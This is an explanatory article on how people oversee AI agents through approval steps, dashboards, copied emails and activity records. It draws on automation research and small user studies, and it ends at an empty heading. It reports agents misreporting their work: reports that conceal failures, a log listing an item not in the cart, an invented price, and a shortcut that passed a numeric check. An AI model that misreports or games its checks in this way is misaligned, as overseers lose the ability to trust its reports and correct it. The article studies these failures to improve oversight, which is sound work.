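# Human oversight of AI agents through dashboards and copied emails

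## What it takes for a person to oversee an AI agent

Human oversight of AI agents means assigning people to watch what the agents do and correct their mistakes. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending emails or changing files, to reach a goal somebody gave it. Most agents today run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent works through many steps and uses other software without a person directing each step.

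Companies have several ways to let a person monitor an AI agent or intervene in its work. Some require approval before action, which means the agent waits until a person accepts a proposed step. Some give a person a dashboard, a screen that shows what one or more agents are doing and may have controls for stepping in. Others copy a manager on the emails the agent sends, either openly (CC) or with the manager's address hidden from the recipient (BCC, or blind copying).

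An online shop might use an agent to answer 200 customer emails a day. The agent reads each message, looks up the order, writes a reply and sends it, and it can grant refunds. The shop has told one employee, the reviewer, to notice and correct the agent's mistakes. The reviewer probably has other work to do, and reading every exchange at two minutes each would take six hours and forty minutes. If the agent gets 2% of its emails wrong, that is four a day. One might grant a refund for an order well past the return deadline, in a polite email with the right name and order number. Silent errors like this make the reviewer's job hard because they trigger no warning and look like correct work.

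Testing an agent beforehand helps, but it cannot replace a human reviewer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when necessary, and judges its effectiveness by how much it reduces the frequency or severity of harm. By that standard, a reviewer who watches an agent all day but never makes a needed correction has not overseen it.

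### Before, during and after an action

A reviewer can step in before the agent acts, while it is working, or afterwards. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish live from delayed oversight by whether the person can still stop an output from taking effect, regardless of how many hours have passed. If the shop holds Monday's refunds overnight and the reviewer checks them on Tuesday morning before any money moves, that is live oversight with a delay by their definition.

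When an AI agent copies a manager on an email to a customer, both receive it at the same time. For the email itself, this is review after action rather than live monitoring, because the manager sees it only once it has been sent. The manager may still have time to stop an action that follows from it. If the email promises a refund that the shop pays three days later, the manager has three days to stop the payment. Blind copying hides the copy from the customer but doesn't change when the manager receives it.

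| Arrangement | When the reviewer can step in | If the reviewer does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Limits set in advance, such as a cap on refunds | Before the agent starts work | The agent works within the limits |
| Approval before action | Before each proposed step | The step does not happen |
| Dashboard, watched live | While the agent works | The agent carries on |
| Copied email (CC or BCC) | After the email has gone, perhaps before the refund | The email stands and the refund follows |
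| Reading the activity record later | After the action | The action stands |

The activity record in the last row is the stored list of an agent's steps, tool uses and stated reasons, which researchers often call a trace. A reviewer may check every item or only a sample.

The right-hand column shows the difference between a "human in the loop" and a "human on the loop", two common phrases in writing on this subject. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate, because the process produces nothing without that person's contribution. The person on the loop is more like a switch, able to stop or redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. They illustrate the point with an older scale of automation. At level 5, the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6, the human has a limited time to veto the action. These levels are adjacent on the scale, but if the shop's reviewer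 goes to lunch, no refunds go out at level 5, while all of them go out at level 6.

One person can hold both positions. The shop might require approval for refunds above $100 and let the rest through while a supervisor watches. Salesforce's customer-service software was a fairly pure case of the second position in 2025. According to *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (2025), supervisors read live transcripts of the agents' chats and can transfer any chat to a human colleague, but this happens only when a supervisor decides to do it.

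Baum and Laux argue that requiring a person's approval is not in itself oversight, since a person who clicks "approve" on everything supplies no judgment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the word more loosely, listing approval checkpoints as one form of oversight alongside live monitoring and batch review. The difference in definition matters little, because both sources call for the person to exercise real judgment, and approval fatigue (the decline in attention when a person must approve many similar actions) is a problem under either definition. The Singapore document also holds that approving every action becomes impossible as agents carry out longer chains of steps. It recommends choosing the form of oversight according to an action's risk, sensitivity and reversibility.

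### Four conditions and their product

Under any oversight arrangement, a reviewer can correct an agent's error only if they see it, recognise it as an error, have the power to act, and act while someone can still prevent or repair the damage.

A person's ability to spot an agent's mistakes depends on what the oversight arrangement shows them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of a later command. The shop's reviewer might approve "refund the customer for the broken kettle" and never see that the agent then entered the price of the whole order. Gaube and colleagues add that monitoring suffers when the relevant signs are hidden, delayed or scattered across systems. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents sometimes produce reports that conceal failures, so the agent's own account may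 not help.

Seeing an agent's action is different from recognizing that it is wrong. A reviewer who sees an improper $240 refund will still approve it if they don't know the returns policy and the date of the order. Gaube and colleagues divide recognition into noticing the sign of a problem and interpreting it correctly, and a reviewer can fail at either.

To have the power to act, an overseer needs permissions, skill and willingness. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. Each tutor read anonymised logs and gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback before letting it change what students saw, so the team used it to update the assistant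 only once. The tutors had the logs and the expertise, but hardly any power to change the assistant. They remained unsure whether their work mattered, even after the researchers had improved their screen. Eight tutors on one course is a small sample, but it is fairly common for overseers to read logs and file comments in this way.

The overseer must also be able to step in soon enough. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a person in the loop is no meaningful control if they arrive after the consequential change. An older guide, *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), gives four factors for judging whether an operator can intervene in time: how long the system takes to have a significant effect, how observable its inner state is, how much attention a person pays it, and how easily an operator can correct a failure. The guide asks only for an order of magnitude for the first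 factor, such as minutes, hours or days. Even that rough estimate is enough to distinguish an email, which the shop cannot recall, from a bank transfer due on Friday.

These conditions form a chain, and probability theory gives its strength as a product:

P(reviewer corrects the error) = P(sees it) × P(recognises it | sees it) × P(has the power to act | sees and recognises it) × P(acts in time | all of the above)

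The vertical bar means "given that", so each factor after the first is a share of the errors that made it through the earlier steps. This matters because the steps are not independent. The errors that appear most clearly on a screen may also be the easiest to recognise, so a recognition rate from a test on obvious errors is a poor guide to the rate for subtle ones.

In a hypothetical case where all four factors are 0.9, the reviewer corrects 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66% of errors. If recognition drops to 0.2 and the others stay the same, the reviewer corrects only about 15%, and more than three of the agent's four daily mistakes go through on average. Making the other three factors perfect would raise the figure only to 20%, since a product of probabilities can never exceed its smallest factor. Doubling recognition to 0.4 would raise it to 29%, so a company in this position would gain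 more from improving recognition than from buying a faster stop button.

Nuclear engineers use the same structure. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus, 2020), a method for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, divides a human action into detection, understanding, decision, execution and coordination between teams, and treats the whole action as failed if any function it needs fails. The probability of failure is 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt), where Pc is the chance of failing at any of those functions and Pt is the chance that the action needs more time than is available. The probability of success is therefore again a product, (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt). The engineers take their numbers from a database of human errors. The shop has no such database, so the formula is mainly useful there for finding the step most likely to fail.

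The product also leaves out false alarms. A reviewer who blocks every refund would score perfectly on recognition but ruin the service. Any report of the detection rate (the share of real errors that the reviewer catches) therefore needs to include the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless actions that the reviewer wrongly stops or flags).

### What research on automation predicts

Psychologists studied people who supervise machines long before AI agents existed, and most of their findings concern the first two links. The best-known statement of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about process plants and aircraft cockpits. It argues that designers may see the human operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can. This leaves the operator with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, plus the job of monitoring the automatic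 system for rare faults. People are bad at this monitoring, and making them keep a log doesn't solve the problem, since they can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Her second point is that operators who only watch stop practising the work they may have to take over, and knowledge they don't use becomes harder to recall. She worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. The shop could slowly lose skills in the same way, since a manager who answered customers for ten years knows what a suspicious refund request looks like, but a successor who has only watched the agent may not. Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents and conclude that overseeing agents makes people less able to oversee them. Their evidence on agents is early and relies largely on interviews and self-reports.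 For instance, experienced programmers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

Bainbridge's third irony is that a company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she wrote. This applies only partly to the refund agent. Her operators could not verify a fast computer's calculations in real time, whereas the shop's reviewer can take the time to open an order and read a reply, though not with 200 emails a day. Her advice that automatic systems "should fail obviously" applies better to the shop, because a fluent email about a wrong refund hides the mistake.

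Bainbridge based her claim about monitoring on research that began in the Second World War. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts. His laboratory studies, and hundreds of hours of watches in later studies by others, showed that observers detect fewer brief, occasional signals as time goes on. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of this work. Mackworth found a robust decline after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed it. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so a company that relies on telling managers to be careful may not get better oversight. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly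 reduced the decline.

The size of the drop varies with the task; *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a 15% fall in detections over 30 minutes of monotonous work. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which the share of trials containing a target varied from 2% to 36%, and observers caught a smaller share of the targets when targets were rarer. The refund agent's errors are as rare as the targets at the bottom of that range.

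Researchers still disagree about whether observers become worse at telling a signal from background, become more reluctant to report a doubtful one, or simply stop looking for a while. Clearer displays would help with the first problem, and making it easier to report a doubt would help with the second. The laboratory signals were mostly flashes or jumps of a clock hand that were gone in a moment, so the vigilance findings apply most directly to someone watching a live dashboard. They apply less to someone reading through yesterday's emails, who can stop and go back.

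Even an alert reviewer may accept a wrong answer because a machine produced it. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no prompt. At the shop, a reviewer would make an error of commission by confirming a refund with the expired date in plain view, and an error of omission by never opening the order because the dashboard showed no warning.

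Wrong suggestions from an AI can make people much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced readers fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%, but more than half of their ratings were still wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

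Those percentages don't transfer to customer emails. The system was simulated and erred in 30% of the later cases, while the refund agent is assumed to err in 2%. Long runs of correct work could make a reviewer more trusting than ten correct mammogram readings did, but the experiment did not test that. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to check independently, which is more useful for designing the reviewer's job. If confirming one refund means opening three other programs, the shop should expect its reviewer to trust the agent instead of checking.

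## What dashboards for supervising agents show and allow

A dashboard can reduce how often the shop's reviewer has to open other programs to confirm a refund. Most dashboards combine a list of running work, an activity record for each task, the agent's stated reasons, machine-written summaries, alerts, and controls for stepping in. The information may come from a software log, a rule somebody wrote, or a language model's text, and any of these can leave out the fact that makes a refund wrong.

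Some dashboards follow a single task, while others summarise the work of many agents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes workflow views, which lay out an agent's plan step by step and change colour as steps finish or fail. It distinguishes these from operational dashboards, which show which agents are running, idle or failed, what they cost and how quickly they respond. Companies' own pages are a good source for what these screens display, but they are not evidence that the screens help reviewers catch more mistakes.

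### The list of running work

Microsoft Agent 365 is a product for managing a company's agents. Organisations have registered more than 50 million agents in it since its launch in May 2026, according to Microsoft (2026). A company can assign an agent an "agent manager", who follows the agent's work through a tab in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program. Microsoft divides that work into sessions. A session starts with a trigger, such as an incoming email, and includes everything the agent does until the session ends. Each session has a title, a start time, a link to the place where it happened and a status of Running, Completed or Failed.

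In Teams chats, a session ends after 30 minutes of inactivity, while in Outlook a session covers the whole email thread. This grouping saves the manager from piecing an exchange together, but it can make a single step easy to miss. Suppose a customer of the online shop asks on Monday for a refund on a coffee machine she bought five months ago, and the agent wrongly grants it. On Thursday she asks when the money will arrive, and the agent answers correctly. The dashboard shows one status for the whole thread and lists Thursday's correct reply as the last action.

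Microsoft's AI assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, has a similar activity view, still in preview, with an extra status for tasks that are waiting for the user's input. The level of detail varies with the type of agent. Microsoft keeps this history for 30 days, so if the shop's accountant notices the refund six weeks later, the session will no longer be there.

The Codex app, which OpenAI released in February 2026 for managing several coding agents at once, gives each agent its own thread and groups the threads by project, as OpenAI's *Introducing the Codex app* explains. Users can also schedule recurring jobs, such as sorting new bug reports, and the results go into a queue for review. The agent is now part of ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Codex* still describes it as a "command center" for agents working in parallel.

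### Activity records and stated reasons

When a manager opens a session in Agent 365, the activity record lists the agent's actions, such as changing a customer's details or sending an email. An action appears only if the developer has set up the software to log it, so the agent may have issued a refund even if the record doesn't show one. Microsoft advises managers who can't see an expected action to check with the developer that the logging works.

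*Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) includes a sample record from an agent that writes group emails. It shows the agent starting, a language model writing the email, and the software putting an approval request in a person's queue. The person asks for changes, including moving an event to October 31, and the model starts on a new version. The entries show who asked for what and in which order, but they don't include the text of the email or the list of recipients, so a reader can't check whether the new version has the right date.

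The sample also shows a language model deciding when to involve the person. The instructions called for approval "after email is generated", and the model read the earlier entries in the record to determine whether that had happened. In a system like this, a gap in the record could delay the approval request and mislead anyone who reads it later.

Entries can also be false. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a user study of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research prototype, in which the log listed three items in a shopping cart when the browser showed two, and the user believed the log. The shop's payment provider keeps a separate list of refunds, which is a better source than the agent's own account.

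Agent 365 can also display the agent's "thought process", an optional explanation of why it acted. A model generates this text, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note that such explanations may not match the process that produced the result. They can still be useful as claims to check. If the agent writes that the coffee machine is within the 30-day return period, the reviewer can compare that with the order date. An error is harder to catch in a reason like "the customer reports a fault, so a refund is appropriate", which sounds sensible and doesn't mention a date.

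### Summaries and progress bars

Activity records get long, so designers condense them. Agent 365 adds an AI-generated summary to each session. In the coffee machine case, the summary might read, "Customer reported a faulty machine; agent issued a refund and confirmed by email." Every word would be true, and a reviewer would have no reason to look further.

In *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), each step of the agent's plan has a banner with the individual actions underneath. When a step is complete, its actions collapse so that they don't overwhelm the screen, and a progress bar counts the completed steps. However, the Orchestrator, the AI component that assigns work to the other agents, judges whether a step is complete. If it wrongly accepts a step, the bar can still reach the end, and the actions that would reveal the mistake are already collapsed.

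*Project Progress Desk* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a university lab's tool that shows about three dozen coding projects on a single screen, each with a name, a percentage and a progress bar. When an agent finishes a piece of work, it files a receipt listing the result, the supporting files, any obstacle and the next step. The software accepts the receipt only if the work is on the project's checklist and the files are in the project folder and match their hashes, which are short codes that change if a file's contents change. The dark part of the bar shows progress backed by receipts, and the lighter part shows an agent's earlier estimate, which is kept with its date.

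In one simulated example, a set of 30 test runs makes up 30% of a project. An agent files a receipt that raises the number of finished runs from 17 to 23, so the project's completion rises by 6/30 × 30 = 6 percentage points, from 58.4% to 64.4%. A user can trace those six points to particular files. The automatic check confirms that the files exist and haven't changed since the agent filed the receipt, but a person still has to open them to check that the runs were set up properly and that the agent read the results correctly.

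About 30 members of the lab use the tool. In one workspace on November 3, 2026, ten of 36 projects were blocked or waiting for a decision. Another project was only 25% complete even though all 30 checks of its components had passed, because the agents had not finished putting the components together. Ye and colleagues have not yet compared the tool with an ordinary project table in a controlled study, so the evidence for it is their own daily use.

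### Alerts and requests for a person

Many designs send reviewers a message when an agent needs their input, because a list works only if somebody looks at it. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, first had its email assistant contact people through the chat program Slack, but notifications were easy to lose track of there and unanswered ones piled up. The company replaced this with the Agent Inbox, a separate screen modelled on an email inbox and a customer-support ticket system. It shows every open request in one place, though at launch it could sort them only by time, not by importance.

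Chase (2025), in *Introducing ambient agents*, sorts the requests into three types, with an example of each from email:

- **Notify:** the agent flags something it is not able to handle, such as a document waiting for a signature.
- **Question:** the agent lacks a piece of information, such as whether its user wants to attend a conference.
- **Review:** the agent has drafted an email, and the user approves it, edits it or asks for changes.

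Of these, only a review would reliably bring the coffee machine refund to the reviewer's attention. An agent asks a question when it detects a gap, so it won't ask about a late refund that it has treated as routine. A fixed rule, however, can trigger a review. If the shop's developer has made every refund wait for review, the wrong refund arrives in the inbox along with all the correct ones. Chase writes that with explicit approval "you can be sure that no errant email will get sent", but that is true only if the person approving it spots the error. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* documents the company's current software, which checks each proposed action against a policy that the developer can configure. The person can then approve the action, edit it, reject it with feedback or, when the agent has asked a question, answer directly.

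Magentic-UI uses fixed rules and a language model's judgment to decide which actions need the user's approval. Its developers, Mozannar and colleagues, label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the user must approve it, while scrolling down a page never is and goes ahead without approval. Clicking a button might be either, so the model decides case by case whether to ask. The agents can also stop to ask for help, but they are instructed to do this as little as possible. The developers chose the wording of that instruction through informal testing, because they had no clear measure of when an interruption is worthwhile.

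In customer service, the alert often depends on the customer. Intercom, a software company, says its customer-service agent Fin passes a conversation to a human colleague if the customer asks for one or shows frustration. This is a sensible way to find people the agent has let down, but it would probably miss errors in the customer's favor. A customer who has just received $240 she wasn't entitled to is unlikely to ask for a human or show frustration.

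### Pausing, correcting, taking over and undoing

Magentic-UI gives the user controls before, during and after the agent's work. The user first sees the proposed plan as a list of plain-language steps, can rewrite any of them, and has to accept the plan before work starts. While the agent works, a live view of its web browser fills half of the main panel. The user can pause the agent at any point and take over the browser, for example to choose a different seat on a shuttle bus the agent is booking. The user can then tell the agent what has changed and let it continue. At the end, the user can ask follow-up questions about the answer or review the actions that led to it.

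These controls suit someone working with an agent on one task. The shop's reviewer could use them to stop the coffee machine refund, but only by watching that session in the seconds before the agent issued it.

At the other extreme, the activity view in Microsoft 365 Copilot is read-only, and users can't rerun a task from it. A reviewer who found the wrong refund there would have to stop the payment in the shop's payment system and then write to the customer separately. Agent 365 lets administrators revoke an agent's access to company systems. That would prevent further wrong refunds but leave the day's other customers without a reply.

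Some systems let people go back to the step where an agent went wrong, as well as watch it or shut it down. LangChain's *UX for Agents, Part 2* gives the example of an agent that makes a bad choice at step 4 of 10 and describes three ways to correct it. The person can write the correct action by hand and let the agent continue. They can tell the agent what was wrong and ask it to try again. Or they can change the agent's instructions as they stood at step 4 and rerun the work from there, so that the agent never sees its earlier mistake. Users of the coding agent Devin can similarly rewind its work to a particular moment and issue corrections from there.

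Rewinding an agent doesn't undo its effects on the outside world, though. If step 4 was the refund, the agent can go back and refuse it, but the customer still has the first email and perhaps the money. The article *Agents Need Supervision Surfaces* therefore limits its "revert" button to local changes that can be undone.

Coding agents have an advantage here because their work can stay separate until someone wants it. In the Codex app, each agent works on an isolated copy of the code. A developer can read the agent's changes, comment on them, edit them by hand, or let the agent carry on without affecting the developer's own copy. By default, the agent must also ask permission before running commands that need extra access, such as to the internet. The shop can't isolate its emails to customers this way, but it can get some of the same protection by holding refunds overnight.

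### A small test of a clearer layout

People may find the same information faster in one dashboard than in another. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a dashboard that draws agents as workers in a cartoon office. Each agent has a desk with tabs for its activity, task, files and debugging messages. Users can view the activity as a feed that separates the agent's reasoning from its tool use, a timeline of where the time went, a technical log of each call to the language model, or a plain list of commands and their output. They can interrupt the agent by typing a message, or edit the task description, which the agent rereads after its current turn.

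The researchers recruited eight people and gave each two activity records from finished tasks. In one task an agent had trained an image classifier, and in the other it had tried to improve a prompt for answering medical questions. Each participant read one record in AgentGUI and the other in the Hermes Dashboard, the standard viewer for the agent that did the work. Half started with AgentGUI. For each record they answered 14 or 15 questions about what the agent had done, how long it had spent, which files it had produced and what had gone wrong.

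| | AgentGUI | Hermes Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per question | 90 seconds | 145 seconds |
| Questions answered correctly | 93% | 80% |

The difference in time was 38% (p = 0.023), meaning that a gap at least this large would arise about 2% of the time if the choice of dashboard made no difference. The difference in accuracy had a p-value of 0.031, but one very low score of 50% on the Hermes Dashboard accounts for part of that gap. Participants also reported less effort and frustration with AgentGUI.

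With eight participants, the statistical test has 2⁸ = 256 possible arrangements of the results, and the smallest p-value it can give is 2/256, or about 0.008. The result for questions about how the agent had spent its time had this p-value, which is possible only if all eight people were faster with AgentGUI. Participants were also significantly faster on questions about the agent's files. For the other three types of question, the average time fell, but not significantly.

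That is decent evidence that layout affects how quickly people can look things up, but weaker evidence about oversight. Participants were told what to look for and given guidance on where to find it, whereas the shop's reviewer has to notice an expired return date unprompted. The records came from finished runs, so nobody had to step in while an agent was working. Zhao and colleagues also describe their participants as a rather homogeneous group and leave tests of live human steering to future work.

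They did test an automated manager, a language model that breaks a task into criteria, looks for evidence that the agent has met them and sends the agent back to work if it hasn't. Agents using models of four sizes had to produce 15 files from an invented patient's medical chart, with 50 runs for each size. One audit raised the completion rate from 44% to 78% for the second-largest model and from 92% to 98% for the largest. The scoring program checked only whether the 15 files were there, so an agent could score 100% even if the medical information in them was wrong.

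### Counting the work of many agents

A company with hundreds of agents can't read every session, so it relies on totals. Agent 365 has an overview page for administrators that covers the last 30 days. According to Microsoft, its main figures are the number of agents, users and sessions, the total time agents spent running, and the "exception rate". The page also charts daily users and shows cards for urgent jobs, such as dealing with agents that have no owner. Finding these agents is valuable because they may well have no reviewer either. A companion screen, Agent Map, groups agents into clusters, and administrators can filter it and open the details of a single agent.

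The exception rate is harder to use. Microsoft's page defines it as the share of sessions that "completed without errors, meaning the agent finished the intended task", although the name suggests the share that went wrong. An administrator who sees 98% could reasonably conclude that nearly all sessions failed or that nearly all succeeded. The definition also equates finishing without errors with finishing the intended task. Software can detect that a session ended without a technical error, but whether the agent did what the company wanted depends on the return policy, the order and the customer.

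Intercom's reports for Fin count resolutions instead. A resolution is confirmed if the customer writes something like "that helped" after Fin's last answer, and assumed if the customer leaves without asking for more help. According to Intercom's guidance, assumed resolutions can include customers who left frustrated. Intercom stops counting a resolution if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help. Its report template shows confirmed and assumed resolutions separately, along with the share of conversations Fin escalates and a customer experience score. These figures describe how conversations ended, which matters to the businesses using Fin because they pay $0.99 for each resolution.

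Cheng and colleagues propose a dashboard that also charts how often people intervene. A decline could mean that the agents are making fewer mistakes or that the reviewers have stopped looking. Selecting a chart opens a chat with a language model, which writes an analysis and answers questions about the trend. The manager is then reading a model's interpretation of a chart, which itself summarizes a log of the agents' actions. Cheng and colleagues don't report testing whether this helps managers understand their agents better.

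### One wrong refund on both kinds of screen

In the coffee machine example, the agent refunded $240 for a machine the customer had bought five months earlier, although the shop's policy allows returns for only 30 days. A silent error like this may barely show in a session view like the one in Agent 365 or in fleet totals like those of Microsoft and Intercom. The table shows how the refund would appear in each, with invented wording for the entries.

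| Screen | Item | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|
| One session | Trigger | Email from a customer |
| One session | Actions | Looked up order, issued refund of $240, sent email |
| One session | Stated reason, if available | "The customer reports a fault, so a refund is appropriate" |
| One session | Summary | Faulty coffee machine, refund issued and confirmed |
| One session | Status | Completed |
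| Whole fleet | Total sessions | One more |
| Whole fleet | Sessions without errors | One more |
| Whole fleet | Resolutions | One more, after the customer writes "thanks" |

The session view at least gives the reviewer a chance to catch the mistake, because it shows the refund and its amount, and someone who knows the policy might open the order to check the date. The status "Completed" is accurate, but the agent should have refused the refund, and the status would be the same either way.

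The fleet totals contain no such clue. If the agent sends 200 emails a day and 2% are wrong, it sends 120 wrong emails in 30 days. The dashboard still shows a success rate of 100% if every session ends without a technical error, and it would show the same rate if the number of wrong emails doubled to 240.

A resolution rate can fall when the agent acts correctly. If the agent had correctly refused the refund, the customer might have argued or asked for a human, and Intercom would not have counted a resolution. A manager who adjusted the agent to raise the rate could end up with more refunds on orders past the return deadline. The shop would learn more by counting those refunds, which it can do from its own order dates and its payment provider's records, without relying on the agent's account.

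## Whether people find errors in an agent's activity record

The dashboard has no cue for the shop's reviewer to check the date of the coffee machine order. In two controlled experiments from 2026, people in a similar position caught 54% and 39% of an agent's errors, even though the instructions gave them good reason to check. The tasks were web research and programming, not customer email, and the samples were small, so the exact percentages matter less than how people missed the errors.

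### Small mistakes in everyday tasks

The most detailed evidence on activity records comes from three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues of Magentic-UI, the Microsoft research prototype. Each study had 12 participants. All of them worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents, so they were probably better prepared than most managers.

The researchers first watched people use the agent to run several tasks at once. Participants asked it to put a Hawaiian pizza in a shopping cart, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could step in or try again, so the results reflect a person and an agent working together.

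| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 9 | 1 | The log listed an item that wasn't in the cart |
| Tuna appetizers | 10 | 5 | The agent didn't scroll down to the appetizer section |
| Aquarium passes | 12 | 10 | The agent estimated a ticket price it couldn't find |

Of the 31 attempts, 16 ended with a wrong result. That figure leaves out any mistakes people corrected along the way, so it isn't a detection rate. The aquarium task comes closer to providing a detection rate. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Only two people noticed that, one because Magentic-UI raised it and the other because they happened to be watching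 at the right moment.

Some participants noticed a problem but accepted it. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Another received five of the six tuna recipes and called that "probably good enough", which is reasonable for recipes but wouldn't be for a refund policy. Several people concentrated on the final answer, or looked further only if something in it seemed unlikely. This habit can catch mistakes that look odd, but not silent errors.

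Reading the whole record is often unrealistic. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages and left a log of 7,230 words. To check the two-city answer against the full log, a person reading 240 words a minute would need about half an hour.

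### Three shorter displays

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore tried three ways of condensing the record. The Flowchart showed the agent's main actions as linked boxes. The Citation display explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the supporting screenshots. The Specification dropped the order of events and listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. It also listed the agent's assumptions, for example that a family buying a museum membership didn't want guest passes.

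Twelve people, eight of them from the earlier study, used these displays to judge finished tasks. They could answer that the result was correct or incorrect, or that they didn't have enough information, and for some tasks the researchers accepted the last answer as right. Each display came with three tasks, two of which the agent had got wrong.

| Display | Correct judgments when the agent was wrong | Correct judgments when the agent was right | Average time per task |
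|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

People accepted most of the wrong answers when they used the Flowchart. They did much better with the Specification, but each display had its own tasks, so some of the difference may exist because the errors in the Specification tasks were easier to spot. The percentages for wrong answers are also based on only 23 judgments per display.

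Participants took more than two minutes longer per task with the Specification than with the other displays. They found it disconnected from what the agent had done and went back to the full record eight times, compared with four for the Flowchart and two for the Citation display. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that this inconvenience might encourage people to think harder, though they haven't tested the idea.

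The researchers made all three displays by hand and followed the agent's account even where it was false. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the Specification showed a tick. Such a summary can help reviewers see what to check, but they can't rely on it to be correct.

### Why a reasonable process makes a wrong answer look right

In the comparison of displays, half of the participants justified accepting a wrong answer by pointing to the agent's process. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." Another thought it was logical that the agent had started by visiting the website and opening its directory of people.

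These people judged answers by whether the agent's plan made sense. A bad plan is a good reason to distrust an answer, and some participants caught errors by noticing a missing step. But an agent can follow a good plan and still misread a page, stop scrolling too early or use the wrong price, and the outline of its process will look the same as it would for a correct answer.

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how little a reasonable outline can tell a reviewer:

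odds that the answer is right, given the evidence = odds beforehand × P(evidence | right) / P(evidence | wrong)

Suppose an agent gives 100 answers and half are right. If the process looks reasonable for all 50 right answers and for 40 of the 50 wrong ones, then 50 of the 90 reasonable-looking answers are right. Seeing a reasonable process therefore raises the chance that an answer is right from 50% to only 56%. A more specific check, which all the right answers but only 10 of the wrong ones pass, would raise it to 83%.

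In the coffee machine case, the outline is "looked up order, issued refund, sent email". The agent takes those steps whether the customer bought the machine two weeks ago or five months ago. The outline is equally likely in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a reviewer can't tell from the steps whether the refund met the 30-day limit. Correctly checking the order date against that limit would catch any late refund.

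Supporting evidence can mislead people in a similar way. Some participants accepted a wrong answer because they could see screenshots for everything they wanted to check. Screenshots show only the pages the agent visited, so people can't use them to spot a better source it never opened. "We can only validate by the path they go through," one person said of the agent's citations. In a later experiment, participants often checked the parts that were easiest to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere. The arithmetic in an aquarium calculation, for example, can be correct even if the ticket price is invented.

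The process still matters, because an agent can reach an acceptable answer by an unacceptable route. Passi and Singh observed this in a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on routine research tasks. One task used video of fruit flies exposed to a small light. The agent had to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average those figures across the group.

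The agent's results fell within the permitted margin of error, so the scientists at first believed it had succeeded. When they traced its steps, they found that it had used one fly, which happened to move at close to the average speed, to represent all of them. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". With a less typical fly, the same shortcut would have produced a wrong number. The scientists found the error by comparing the agent's steps with a specific laboratory rule, "compute per fly, then average", which is a much stricter test than asking whether the steps seem sensible.

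### Faster and more confident, with the same errors missed

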